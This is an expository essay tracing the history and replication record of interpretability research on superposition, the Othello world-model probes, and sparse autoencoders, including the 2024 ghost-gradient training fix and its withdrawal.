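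Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has ½. Total capacity is limited, so the loss is minimized by giving more to whichever feature reduces it most. This continues until a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Some features are important enough to reach the maximum of 1 before that point, and others get none.

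Redwood's network had to compute a weighted sum of squares, whereas Anthropic's had only to store its inputs and recover them. This made an exact solution possible. A feature shares dimensions only if its importance v satisfies

2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

where λ is a cut-off that depends on the total capacity and k is the kurtosis, a measure of how much rare, large values dominate. A normal distribution has k = 3, at which point the range is empty and no sharing occurs. A feature that is absent 90% of the time and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1 has k = 18, so features share if their importance is between about 0.12λ and λ.

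In both toy models, very important features get their own dimension, very unimportant ones get none, and features share dimensions only when they are sparse. The geometry differs, however. In Anthropic's model, features form small separate groups, and their capacity stays near ½ over a wide range of settings. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, all the sharing features belong to one large group, and their capacities vary smoothly. This matters for interpretability because each neuron can be limited to a few features in small groups but responds to many in a large one. The pentagons and tetrahedra therefore depend on the task, and the fact that some of the replicators reproduced parts of the geometry in the same toy model is little reason to expect those shapes in a language model.

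Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) asked in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* whether polysemantic neurons are necessary. They steered the training of toy networks towards a different solution, in which more neurons responded to a single feature and the loss was no higher. Adding neurons also increased the number that responded to a single feature, but required more computation. At least some polysemantic neurons in these networks were therefore unnecessary, and resulted from the solution that training happened to reach.

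The results of a follow-up article, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), were harder to reproduce exactly. Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network on limited data, with 10,000 features and usually two dimensions. The network memorised the training examples when there were few, storing each as a direction. When there were many, it learned five of the real features and arranged them in a pentagon. Between these extremes, adding data first worsened its performance on new examples, then improved it.

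Jermyn's replication had the same three stages, but the network needed about 20,000 examples to learn real features, compared with 5,000 in the original. In the middle stage, its loss on new examples rose as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Jermyn reran it several times but could not find the cause. The original team suspected a difference in training settings and didn't pursue it, because they cared whether the transition existed, not exactly where it fell. Hobbhahn also found the transition, with a tenth as many features.

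That was reasonable for a toy model, but it shows that a written description may not be enough to reproduce the numbers, even for a two-dimensional network. The same article also complicates the notion of a feature. The network trained on few examples arranged its memorised examples neatly, but anyone who looked for the 10,000 real features in it would have seen a mess.

### Othello and a risky prediction

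The best test of the underlying assumption used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", without the board or the rules. The model predicted a legal move 99.99% of the time, so the team used probes to check whether its activations contained the state of the board.

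Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares when labelling them black, white or empty, only a little better than the roughly 27% for the same probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, had an error rate of 1.7%. Changing the activations until this probe decoded a different board also changed the model's moves to fit that board. The model evidently represented the position and used it, but apparently not in the form of directions. This was evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, which superposition as Elhage and colleagues described it depends on.

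Chris Olah argued that the model might still have a linear code if it used different features from the ones the probes tested for. Neel Nanda, an independent researcher at the time, had the same thought and tested it. The model predicts moves for both players, so the useful feature is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so to read "black" from that code, a probe has to combine the disc's ownership with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can do this.

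In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported up to 99.6% accuracy for linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. They could also flip a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, without the complicated search that editing the board had required. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 with the older method and 2.72 without an edit.

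In a comment on the superposition article, Nanda describes Olah's argument as an informal pre-registered prediction. The prediction deserves credit because the published evidence was against it and the hypothesis could have failed. But it was loose, because "some other set of features" gives a researcher plenty of chances to try again, and Elhage and colleagues had noted that whether a code counts as linear depends on what one considers the features. The answer Nanda found is convincing mainly because it is simple and because adding the directions changed the moves as expected.

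The Othello work also tested linearity more than superposition. Representing the board takes three directions for each of 64 squares, or 192 in total, and the model has 512 dimensions, so the board alone could fit without superposition. The board representation did not explain everything the model did. Late in the game, the model often computed legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, so Nanda and colleagues suspected a second, simpler mechanism.

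The wider finding about the board has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. However, all seven were trained on one small game.

### Do large models work this way?

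Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but thought superposition itself more likely to carry over than the geometry. Their evidence from real models was that the toy model fitted earlier observations. Polysemantic neurons exist, often in the same layer as neurons with a single clear meaning. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they become more common in later layers, where features should be more specific and so rarer. The first MLP layer of a language model is full of them, perhaps because it has to separate rare uses of a token, such as "die" in English, German and Dutch.

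All of these observations were known beforehand, so they show that the theory is consistent with real networks but are only a weak test of it. The team also argued more generally that language models store information about more people than they have neurons. This makes it very plausible that the representations of different people share neurons in some way, but it doesn't establish that the network stores each person as a nearly independent direction.

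Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so they are weak evidence for it. Scherlis and colleagues point out that a network could have exactly as many features as neurons but store them at an angle to the neurons. With two features and two neurons, a 45-degree rotation makes both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature has its own dimension. Researchers would then only need to find the right rotation, whereas superposition requires finding more directions than there are dimensions. Jermyn's group also found that training can produce polysemantic neurons that the network doesn't need.

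A network could also compress information nonlinearly. Elhage and colleagues gave an example in which one number stores two, by rounding the first down and putting the second in the remaining digits. 0.37 and 0.5 could become 0.35, with the 3 coming from the first number and the 5 from the second. They doubted that large models do much of this, because it is hard to learn and the model would have to unpack the numbers before using them, but they called for experiments.

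Some features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues later found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and likewise the months of the year. A circle requires at least two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. This is compatible with superposition, since a network could pack circles as well as lines into a crowded space. But it undermines the simplest version of the theory, in which every feature is one direction, and a method that searches only for single directions could break the circle into pieces.

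*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) connects superposition to scaling, the steady fall in a model's loss as the model grows. If features point in random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between any two is 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions halves the interference. If interference causes most of the error, the loss should fall at the same rate. The experiments use toy networks with 1,000 features and control the amount of superposition through weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Common features were better represented than rare ones, and most features ended up either almost fully represented or absent. A smooth loss curve is indirect evidence, because theories of scaling that don't involve superposition can predict one too.

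Adversarial examples are the other main case. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to them. Because of interference, an attacker can make small changes to many irrelevant features that add up to a false signal for an important one. The team was reluctant to say how much this matters in practice, because there were already good explanations that don't involve superposition, such as the imperceptible but real patterns debated in Distill.

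Stevinson and colleagues extended the idea in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In the summer of 2026, another group repeated the toy experiments and posted the results on a forum. The three main claims held up: attacks exploited interference, networks without superposition were much harder to fool, and attacks transferred best between networks with similarly arranged features.

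The replication's numbers differed from the original's more than its conclusions did. With five dimensions and ten classes, Stevinson and colleagues reported that the network classified 87.2% of attacked inputs correctly, and their released code gave 97.0%. The replicators got 70.5% using a stronger attack with several random restarts, which the paper described but the code left out. Rerunning the code alone would have made the network look more robust than it was. The replication tested only toy models, so it doesn't show how far superposition explains the adversarial examples that fool real image classifiers.

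Anthropic has since found a further problem that superposition would cause. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, looked at the connections between features instead of the features themselves. In the two-feature example above, the weights from inputs to outputs are WᵀW, which works out as

[1, −1]

[−1, 1]

The 1s are useful because they carry each feature to its own output. The −1s, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights, connect each feature to the other's output and exist only because the two features share a dimension. Anyone reading the network's connections would see that feature 1 suppresses feature 2 and might look for a purpose that doesn't exist.

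To compare this with a real model, the team trained two toy networks from different random starting points. The useful weights matched across the two networks, but the interference weights did not. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when it compared two one-layer language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too. The resemblance is partly by design, because the team stopped training the toy networks early to match the language models better. A more realistic version, in which useful weights and interference weights overlap in size, required careful tuning. The team asks readers to treat everything in the note with low confidence.

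If they are right, finding the correct features would not be enough to understand a model, because researchers would still have to separate real connections from interference. Discarding every weight below some size doesn't work, because small weights can be real and large ones can be interference. Testing each connection by ablation would be reliable, but ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Anthropic's attribution graphs, a recent method of tracing how a model arrives at one particular output, were largely an attempt to avoid this problem.

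## Sparse autoencoders from a forum report to a shared method, 2022 to 2023

If language models store features in superposition, researchers have to find those features without knowing their directions or how many there are. Standard tools such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, return too few directions because they can return at most one for each dimension of a layer.

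In its superposition article, Anthropic had suggested either training models that avoid superposition or extracting the features afterwards with dictionary learning. This older technique rewrites each piece of data as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple form of it. In December 2022, a forum report showed that SAEs worked on synthetic data but gave unclear results on a real language model. By October 2023, two groups had published much better results on language models, and an outside researcher had replicated part of the second group's work.

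### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers run a language model over a lot of text, collect the activations from one place in the model, and train the SAE to reproduce them. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an activation vector x goes through three steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a constant vector c, multiplies the result by a matrix E and adds biases b. This gives one number for each entry in the dictionary.
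2. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, so f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b).
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that entry's direction, a vector of length 1, then adds everything up and puts the constant back. With the directions as the columns of a matrix D, the output is x′ = Df + c.

Training adjusts all of these to minimise

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total activity of the SAE's entries, called latents, and λ sets its weight. The papers usually call latents "features", a term that presupposes that they match something the language model uses.

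Suppose a layer with two dimensions carries three features, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and an SAE has learned these directions for both its encoder and its decoder, with all the constants at zero. If only the second feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is (−1.2, 1.6). The encoder computes −1.2, 2 and −0.56, the ReLU changes these to 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8), which equals the original activation.

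A dictionary with four latents pointing along the axes could also rebuild this activation perfectly, as 1.2 to the left plus 1.6 upwards. But its latent values would add up to 2.8 instead of 2, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty would be 0.28 instead of 0.20. Over many activations, the penalty favours directions that allow each activation to be rebuilt from only a few latents.

The penalty also makes the second latent slightly too small. If its value is a, the loss on this activation is (2 − a)² + 0.1a, which is lowest at a = 1.95 rather than 2. SAEs of this kind therefore tend to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

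Interference causes larger errors. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.4, 0.8), and the encoder gives each of them only 0.4. An encoder with its own directions, such as (1, 0.75) for the first latent and (0, 1.25) for the second, recovers both features exactly and still handles each one correctly when it appears alone. However, the SAE then misses the first feature whenever it appears with the third. Researchers disagreed in 2023 about whether to "tie" the encoder to the decoder's directions or let it learn separate ones.

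In practice, many latents are useless. A dead latent never activates, so the ReLU passes no training signal back to its encoder weights and the latent can't recover without help. An ultra-rare latent activates on so few tokens that it contributes almost nothing.

### The interim report and its readers

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture posted the interim report *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders* in mid-December 2022, three months after Anthropic's superposition article. They first wanted to know whether an SAE would find the correct features when they already knew what those features were.

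A forum explainer from June 2023, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, describes this problem as a game. One player secretly picks three directions and reveals only points that combine at most two of them. The other player has to work out the directions from those points. The points all lie on three planes, so the directions are the lines where the planes meet. Without the limit of two, the points would fill the whole space and the directions would be much harder to work out.

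Sharkey's team played a much bigger version. They generated random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added up a few at a time to make synthetic activations. Some of the features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The score for a dictionary was its mean max cosine similarity with the true features:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

For each true feature gᵢ, this finds the most similar latent direction dⱼ, then averages the similarities. Identical directions score 1.

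The SAEs recovered the features almost completely, which surprised the team. They had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions, and this did happen when λ was too low. Recovery worked over almost a tenfold range of λ, and with dictionaries from one to eight times the number of true features.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the team looked for indirect signs that an SAE had found them. On synthetic data, dead latents began to appear once the dictionary was larger than necessary, the losses levelled off recognisably near the best settings, and dictionaries of different sizes matched each other when they were correct. The team then trained SAEs on a six-layer transformer and found none of these patterns clearly. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions.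 The team listed possible reasons, including too little training and the possibility that real features aren't single directions, but did not determine the cause.

Readers on the forum focused on the synthetic data. They argued that it had too little interference to resemble a language model, with only two features per dimension. One group also asked why the team hadn't looked at the distribution of real activations before choosing its assumptions, since the failure on the real model suggested that at least one assumption was wrong. The team agreed that it hadn't considered how strong the interference should be and that this probably explained much of the mismatch.

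Another reader noticed that larger dictionaries needed a larger λ, in a regular pattern, and asked whether the team was dividing the loss by the number of latents. The team had indeed averaged the L1 penalty over the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary's size halved the penalty for the same activity. In its reply, the team defended this choice as practical, though Sharkey later called it "pretty silly". The team corrected the description of the method but left the plots unchanged.

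Because the team found no dead latents, it suggested, with many warnings, that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream might have more than 100,000 features. Sharkey also came to regret this figure, writing in a later comment on the interim report that many people had read too much into it and that the language-model SAEs were probably undertrained.

### New data and open code

At the end of April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted *Minor sparse coding update*, ten slides of further work from January and February. The synthetic data now had eight features per dimension, and the language model had 16 residual dimensions, down from 256. The two sets of plots looked much more alike, but since both the data and the model had changed, the slides don't show which change was responsible.

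The slides also list what a random sample of 31 latents responded to. One fired on the period after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr", and another on the second digit of years such as 1987. The team marked six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded to posts with no upvotes and to the word "my". They had also stopped treating a levelling-off of the losses as a sign of success. In the comments on the accompanying post, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023), they said they had no theoretical reason for the change, but that their way of combining the two losses was hard to interpret.

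By then nobody outside Conjecture had the original code, which was proprietary. On 2 June, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs posted a replication of the synthetic-data experiments and released their own code so that others could extend it. Sharkey had answered their questions, and another researcher had supplied some of the code for generating the data. Cunningham and Riggs also reported that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had replicated the work.

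Two weeks later, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) extended this to a language model with a 32-dimensional residual stream. Cunningham and Riggs traced the regular pattern in the original plots to the division of the L1 penalty. Once they removed the division, the same λ worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. A reader had correctly diagnosed the problem six months before the June post.

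The post also described more precisely how dictionaries disagreed. Some latents had a near-identical partner in a larger dictionary, while many had no closer match there than a random direction would. As dictionaries grew, both groups grew, but the second grew faster. An average over all latents had hidden this pattern. Latents in the first group often looked interpretable, but the post drew no conclusions from this because they had not yet been compared with neurons and other methods. It included a request to readers for a few thousand dollars to pay for that comparison.

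### Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and OpenAI supplied credits for the automated scoring.

To score a latent, the team gave GPT-4 five pieces of text that strongly activated the latent and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on ten other pieces, five that strongly activated it and five random ones. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. One latent, described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as responding to "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

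In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents scored much higher on average than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, PCA or ICA (independent component analysis). The advantage shrank with depth. By the fifth of the six layers, ICA scored about as well, and in the last layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. The team suggested that latents in later layers might be best described by their effect on the output, which was not included in the scoring models' input.

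A second experiment tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should answer "Bob". The team ran Pythia-410M on such a sentence and on a copy with a different name in Bob's place, then counted how many latent values they had to transfer from the second run to the first to change the prediction to the new name. In the middle layer that the paper highlights, this took fewer SAE latents than PCA components, and the transfers changed the activations less. This is stronger evidence than the interpretability scores, although it covers one narrow task.

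The SAEs also lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, or about 0.47 nats of extra loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On MLP layers, so many latents died that a dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons could end up with fewer usable latents than neurons.

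ICLR published the paper the following year as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), with the authors in a different order.

### Anthropic's article, 4 October 2023

Anthropic had meanwhile tried to train models without superposition and given up. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D, each of which determines the next token. Exactly one feature is present at a time. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gives the correct token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise splits the probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits the probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss even though nothing is in superposition.

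The article also qualifies the finding by Jermyn's group that training could produce neurons with a single meaning without hurting the model's performance. Later experiments on more realistic tasks suggested that the result depended on the toy task.

The team therefore turned to SAEs, using a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096. To limit dead latents, they paused four times early in training, found latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps, and pointed each one at an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly. After training, 168 latents (4%) were dead and 292 (7%) were ultra-rare, firing on fewer than one in a million tokens. They excluded both groups from the rest of the analysis.

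The article's best-documented latent responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team held it at its highest value, the model responded to a list of numbers with Arabic text. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of languages, so an analysis of single neurons would have missed this latent. The team also found a latent in a second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, whose activity correlated with the first latent's at 0.91.

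Bricken and colleagues chose such examples because they were easy to test. To assess typical latents, co-author Adam Jermyn scored a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. In this small sample of 162 latents and neurons, the median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons.

Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the SAE's output preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. The article considers such percentages overestimates because their zero point is a model with the whole layer deleted, which performs unusually badly.

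Larger dictionaries also divided latents into more specific ones, which the team called feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits, and the team found on further investigation that the third responded to strings that encode ordinary text. These distinctions were real, but splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has. Bricken and colleagues thought there might be no correct number.

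An SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents might reflect patterns in the text that would appear in the activations of any network, trained or not. To check this, the team randomly shuffled their transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Latents from the trained model scored higher in human scoring, but those from the shuffled model had a higher median automated score. Many of the shuffled model's latents each fired on one particular token, such as "file", which made them very easy to describe and predict.

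A different automated test did distinguish the two models. Claude read a description of a latent and had to guess which tokens the latent made more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for the trained model's neurons and 50%, the level of chance, for the shuffled model's latents. The article's main text describes the shuffled model and concludes that training creates a richer structure than the text alone would, but the shuffled model's scores appear only in the appendix, where they were easy to miss. Cunningham and colleagues had used a similar automated score and compared their latents with random directions in a trained model, but not with latents from a random model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later made that comparison across several model sizes and layers.

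### Comparing the two studies

Three days after Anthropic's article appeared, a member of Cunningham's team posted a comparison of the two methods, noting that Anthropic had not checked it. The main differences were these:

| | Pythia study | Anthropic study |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 6 and 24 | 1 |
| Parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 (an estimate) |
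| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| SAE training data | About 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Encoder and decoder | Same directions | Separate directions |
| Dead latents | No remedy | Resampling during training |

The comparison called the two projects a form of replication of each other. This is true only loosely, because neither repeated the other's measurements. But the two teams used separate code to study different parts of different models, and both found latents that were easier to interpret than neurons. The result evidently didn't depend on one model or the details of one training recipe.

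The teams were connected, however. Sharkey supervised Cunningham's project, and Bricken had commented on a draft of the interim report. In a comment under that report, an Anthropic researcher had said the company was already training similar autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team with concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

### Nanda's replication

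Anthropic invited outside comments, as it had for its earlier articles. Neel Nanda, who had seen preliminary results, wrote his own code and trained an SAE on a different one-layer model, with 2,048 MLP neurons and a smoother activation function, GELU, in place of ReLU. In a comment printed with the article, he reported that "the core results of this paper seem to replicate".

In a quick check, Nanda looked at the first eight latents that weren't ultra-rare, and six seemed interpretable. He said he hadn't studied this rigorously. With a sample of eight, the true share of interpretable latents could be anywhere from about a third to nearly all. Nanda didn't score neurons for comparison or repeat Anthropic's blind test, so his replication supports the claim that SAEs find interpretable latents, but not Anthropic's figures for how much more interpretable they are than neurons.

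Nanda also released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and what he called very rough training code. Anyone could now examine latents without training an SAE first.

Nanda then measured how each latent's direction was spread across the neurons. About 92% were spread over many neurons, 4% were mostly a single neuron, and 4% were mostly a group of two to ten. He had expected many of them to involve only a few neurons. The directions were less evenly spread than random ones would be, so individual neurons still had some relevance. Cunningham and Riggs had found similarly widespread directions in their tiny transformer in June. Nanda could not rule out that the SAE was adding noise to directions that were really simpler.

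Nanda left the SAE's encoder and decoder weights untied and found that the encoder and decoder directions of its latents clearly differed, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. This agreed with Anthropic's earlier observation that encoder directions tilt away from similar latents, which makes those latents less likely to be confused.

Nanda noticed another inefficiency only after training. The model compresses its 2,048 neurons into a residual stream with 512 dimensions, so three-quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activations can't affect anything later in the model, but the SAE still used capacity on them. The same proportion applied to Anthropic's transformer, which compressed 512 neurons into 128 dimensions. Nanda suggested training SAEs on the MLP layer's output instead, after the compression.

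### The ultra-rare latents

The biggest discrepancy was in the useless latents. About 60% of Nanda's latents were ultra-rare and none were dead, while 7% of those in Anthropic's main dictionary were ultra-rare. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Nanda's cut-off was one in 10,000 tokens and Anthropic's was one in a million. Late in training, most of his ultra-rare latents fired more often than once in 32,000 tokens, so Anthropic's cut-off would not have counted them. Still, they formed a cluster well separated from the ordinary latents, and discarding them lowered his reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%. Nanda thought he might have had so many because he used a simpler way of restarting inactive latents.

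The ultra-rare latents had almost identical encoder directions. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average was above 0.95. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Their decoder directions varied widely, so latents that detected nearly the same thing added quite different vectors to the output.

Anthropic had said that its own ultra-rare latents appeared to be an artefact of SAE training. Nanda tested this by training a second SAE from a different random starting point. Its ultra-rare latents had nearly the same average encoder direction as those in the first SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. A pure accident of training should not have produced the same direction twice, so Nanda suspected that it reflected something real about the transformer. He could not interpret the direction, and when he trained an SAE that was forced to avoid it, another ultra-rare cluster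 formed around a new shared direction.

One forum reader suggested that the latents were becoming dead. When a useless latent fires, the L1 penalty pushes its encoder towards firing less, so if one direction is best for not firing, all the useless latents will drift towards it. The penalty doesn't push the decoders in a common direction, which would explain why theirs were scattered. Anthropic's observation that longer training killed more of the ultra-rare latents fits this explanation. Nanda found it persuasive, but it also implied that the latents would fire less and less often, and he had seen their frequency rise after about 1.6 billion tokens.

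Another reader pointed out that functions such as ReLU and GELU cut off negative values, which makes MLP activations lopsided, and wondered whether this explained the shared direction. Nanda later trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of a two-layer model and got some dead latents but few ultra-rare ones. He had changed both the model and the type of activation, so this didn't identify the cause. His best guess, which combined both views, was that a quirk of SAE training was picking up some odd property of transformers. In February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan at Anthropic investigated further in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, starting from his observations.

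## Training fixes announced and withdrawn in public, January to April 2024

As researchers trained larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a growing share of the latents stopped firing during training and never recovered. These dead latents wasted computation, so anyone who wanted to apply SAEs to large models had to deal with them. In early 2024, Anthropic proposed a fix called ghost gradients, disclosed a bug in it a month later, and dropped it a month after that. Outsiders could follow this because Anthropic published short research updates on 23 January, 23 February, 21 March and 26 April.

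### Two ways to revive a latent

A dead latent gets no training signal because its pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU, is negative on every input. The ReLU turns that number into zero whether it is −3 or −2.9.

Anthropic used resampling in its October 2023 article. This method restarts dead latents by pointing them at activations that the SAE is reconstructing badly, but the loss jumps after each restart and takes time to settle.

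Arthur Conmy had tested resampling on a one-layer model in the forum post *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, and ranked it second in importance only to the number of latents. Restarting dead latents with random weights worked much less well than a version of Anthropic's procedure. Conmy judged the SAEs by two measures that other groups also used. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token, and loss recovered is the percentage of the layer's contribution that the SAE's output preserves. Anthropic's main SAE had scored 79% on loss recovered. A better SAE recovers more loss at the same L0.

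Ghost gradients, which Anthropic proposed on 23 January, work continuously instead:

1. Find the latents that haven't fired for 2 million tokens, and compute their values with an exponential function in place of the ReLU.
2. Add up what these latents would contribute, and scale the sum to half the length of the SAE's current error, meaning the part of the activation that it has failed to reconstruct.
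3. Measure the squared distance between this sum and the error, scale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

The exponential gives dead latents a training signal. It turns a pre-activation of −3 into 0.050 and one of −2.9 into 0.055, so a small change in the encoder weights now changes the output.

Suppose the SAE's reconstruction is missing the vector (2, 0), and its only dead latent points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). After scaling, the latent's ghost output, which is never added to the reconstruction, is (0.6, 0.8), and its squared distance from the missing vector is 2.60. Making the latent 10% more active would reduce this to 2.57, and turning it to point along (1, 0) would reduce it to 1. Training therefore raises the latent's pre-activation and turns the latent towards the missing vector.

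Anthropic wrote that ghost gradients worked "significantly better" than resampling and often left no dead latents. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the computation, but with resampling more than half the latents in a very large SAE could still die, so a smaller SAE with ghost gradients was often a better use of compute.

### An adopter within ten days

On 2 February 2024, Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* released 12 SAEs with about 25,000 latents each. Bloom was in a research training programme, with Nanda and Conmy as mentors. A week earlier, an SAE with 50,000 latents had taken 20 hours to train on a billion tokens. The new ones took about three hours each on 300 million tokens, and Bloom attributed much of the improvement to ghost gradients.

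By the next day, a reader had found that the code mistakenly applied the ReLU before the exponential, which turns both −3 and −2.9 into exactly 1. The encoder weights of a dead latent therefore still received no gradient, so ghost gradients could not have been reviving latents as intended.

Bloom ran further experiments and concluded that there were few dead latents mainly because the SAEs were smaller. The smaller size also helps explain the speed, since training half as many latents on 30% of the tokens should by itself be about 6.7 times faster, almost exactly the gain Bloom reported. With the mistake fixed, ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead latents.

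Two notes at the top of the post describe the error and the follow-up, and Bloom corrected one passage further down. Another passage still says that so few dead latents would be impossible without ghost gradients.

### The shared direction and a helpful bug

Anthropic's February update first explained why the ultra-rare latents in Nanda's replication had almost identical encoder directions. Templeton, Batson and Henighan found that these latents have nearly all their encoder weight on a few transformer neurons that are weakly active on all text. Ordinary latents have similar weights on those neurons but also have large weights on others.

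The explanation depends on the constant vector that the SAE subtracts from each activation before encoding it. A neuron that barely varies then has nearly the same value on every input. If that value is 0.2, a weight of −5 on that neuron lowers the latent's pre-activation by 1 on every input, just as lowering its bias by 1 would. The L1 penalty pushes a latent that represents nothing useful to fire less, and changing these weights is another way to achieve that. All the useless latents therefore drift in the same direction.

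This supports the forum reader's 2023 suggestion that the latents were dying. It also explains why Nanda found the same direction in two separately trained SAEs, since both were trained on the same transformer, with the same weakly active neurons. The explanation came less than five months after Nanda's report. The team called it a "potential account", but it fits the evidence well.

In the same update, Tom Conerly disclosed that a bug in Anthropic's ghost-gradient code had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse. Conerly also narrowed the January claim, saying that ghost gradients were a big improvement on one-layer models but that early experiments on larger models showed little difference. The team didn't have a good understanding of why or when they helped.

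### Withdrawal, replication and replacement

On 21 March, Anthropic wrote that it had made other changes to its training process, including bug fixes, and no longer saw meaningful improvements from several of its earlier fixes. According to notes on the older pages, ghost gradients were one of those earlier fixes. The team said that later changes had superseded the January result, but did not say the result had been wrong. It withheld details of those changes until it had checked them further.

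Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own tests on 19 April in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. Senthooran Rajamanoharan found that ghost gradients were better than doing nothing about dead latents, but typically recovered less loss than resampling at the same L0. This held even for a one-layer model, where Anthropic had reported a big improvement.

Rajamanoharan also worked out what was probably wrong. Step 2 scales the combined output of the dead latents to a fixed length, however many there are. If D latents are dead, each receives a push proportional to 1/D, so the last dead latent in a large SAE gets a very large one. Multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of dead latents, D/N, makes the push proportional to 1/N, which doesn't depend on D. With this change, ghost gradients did about as well as resampling on models of up to 2.8 billion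 parameters.

The same reasoning suggests why Anthropic's bug helped. When the code marks all N latents as dead, D equals N, and each push is again proportional to 1/N. In DeepMind's tests, the original method improved steadily as this initial period grew from zero to 100,000 steps, while the corrected method did not improve. Anthropic's January results presumably came from the code with the bug, so anyone who followed the published description exactly would have built a weaker method than the one Anthropic tested. This may explain part of the disagreement.

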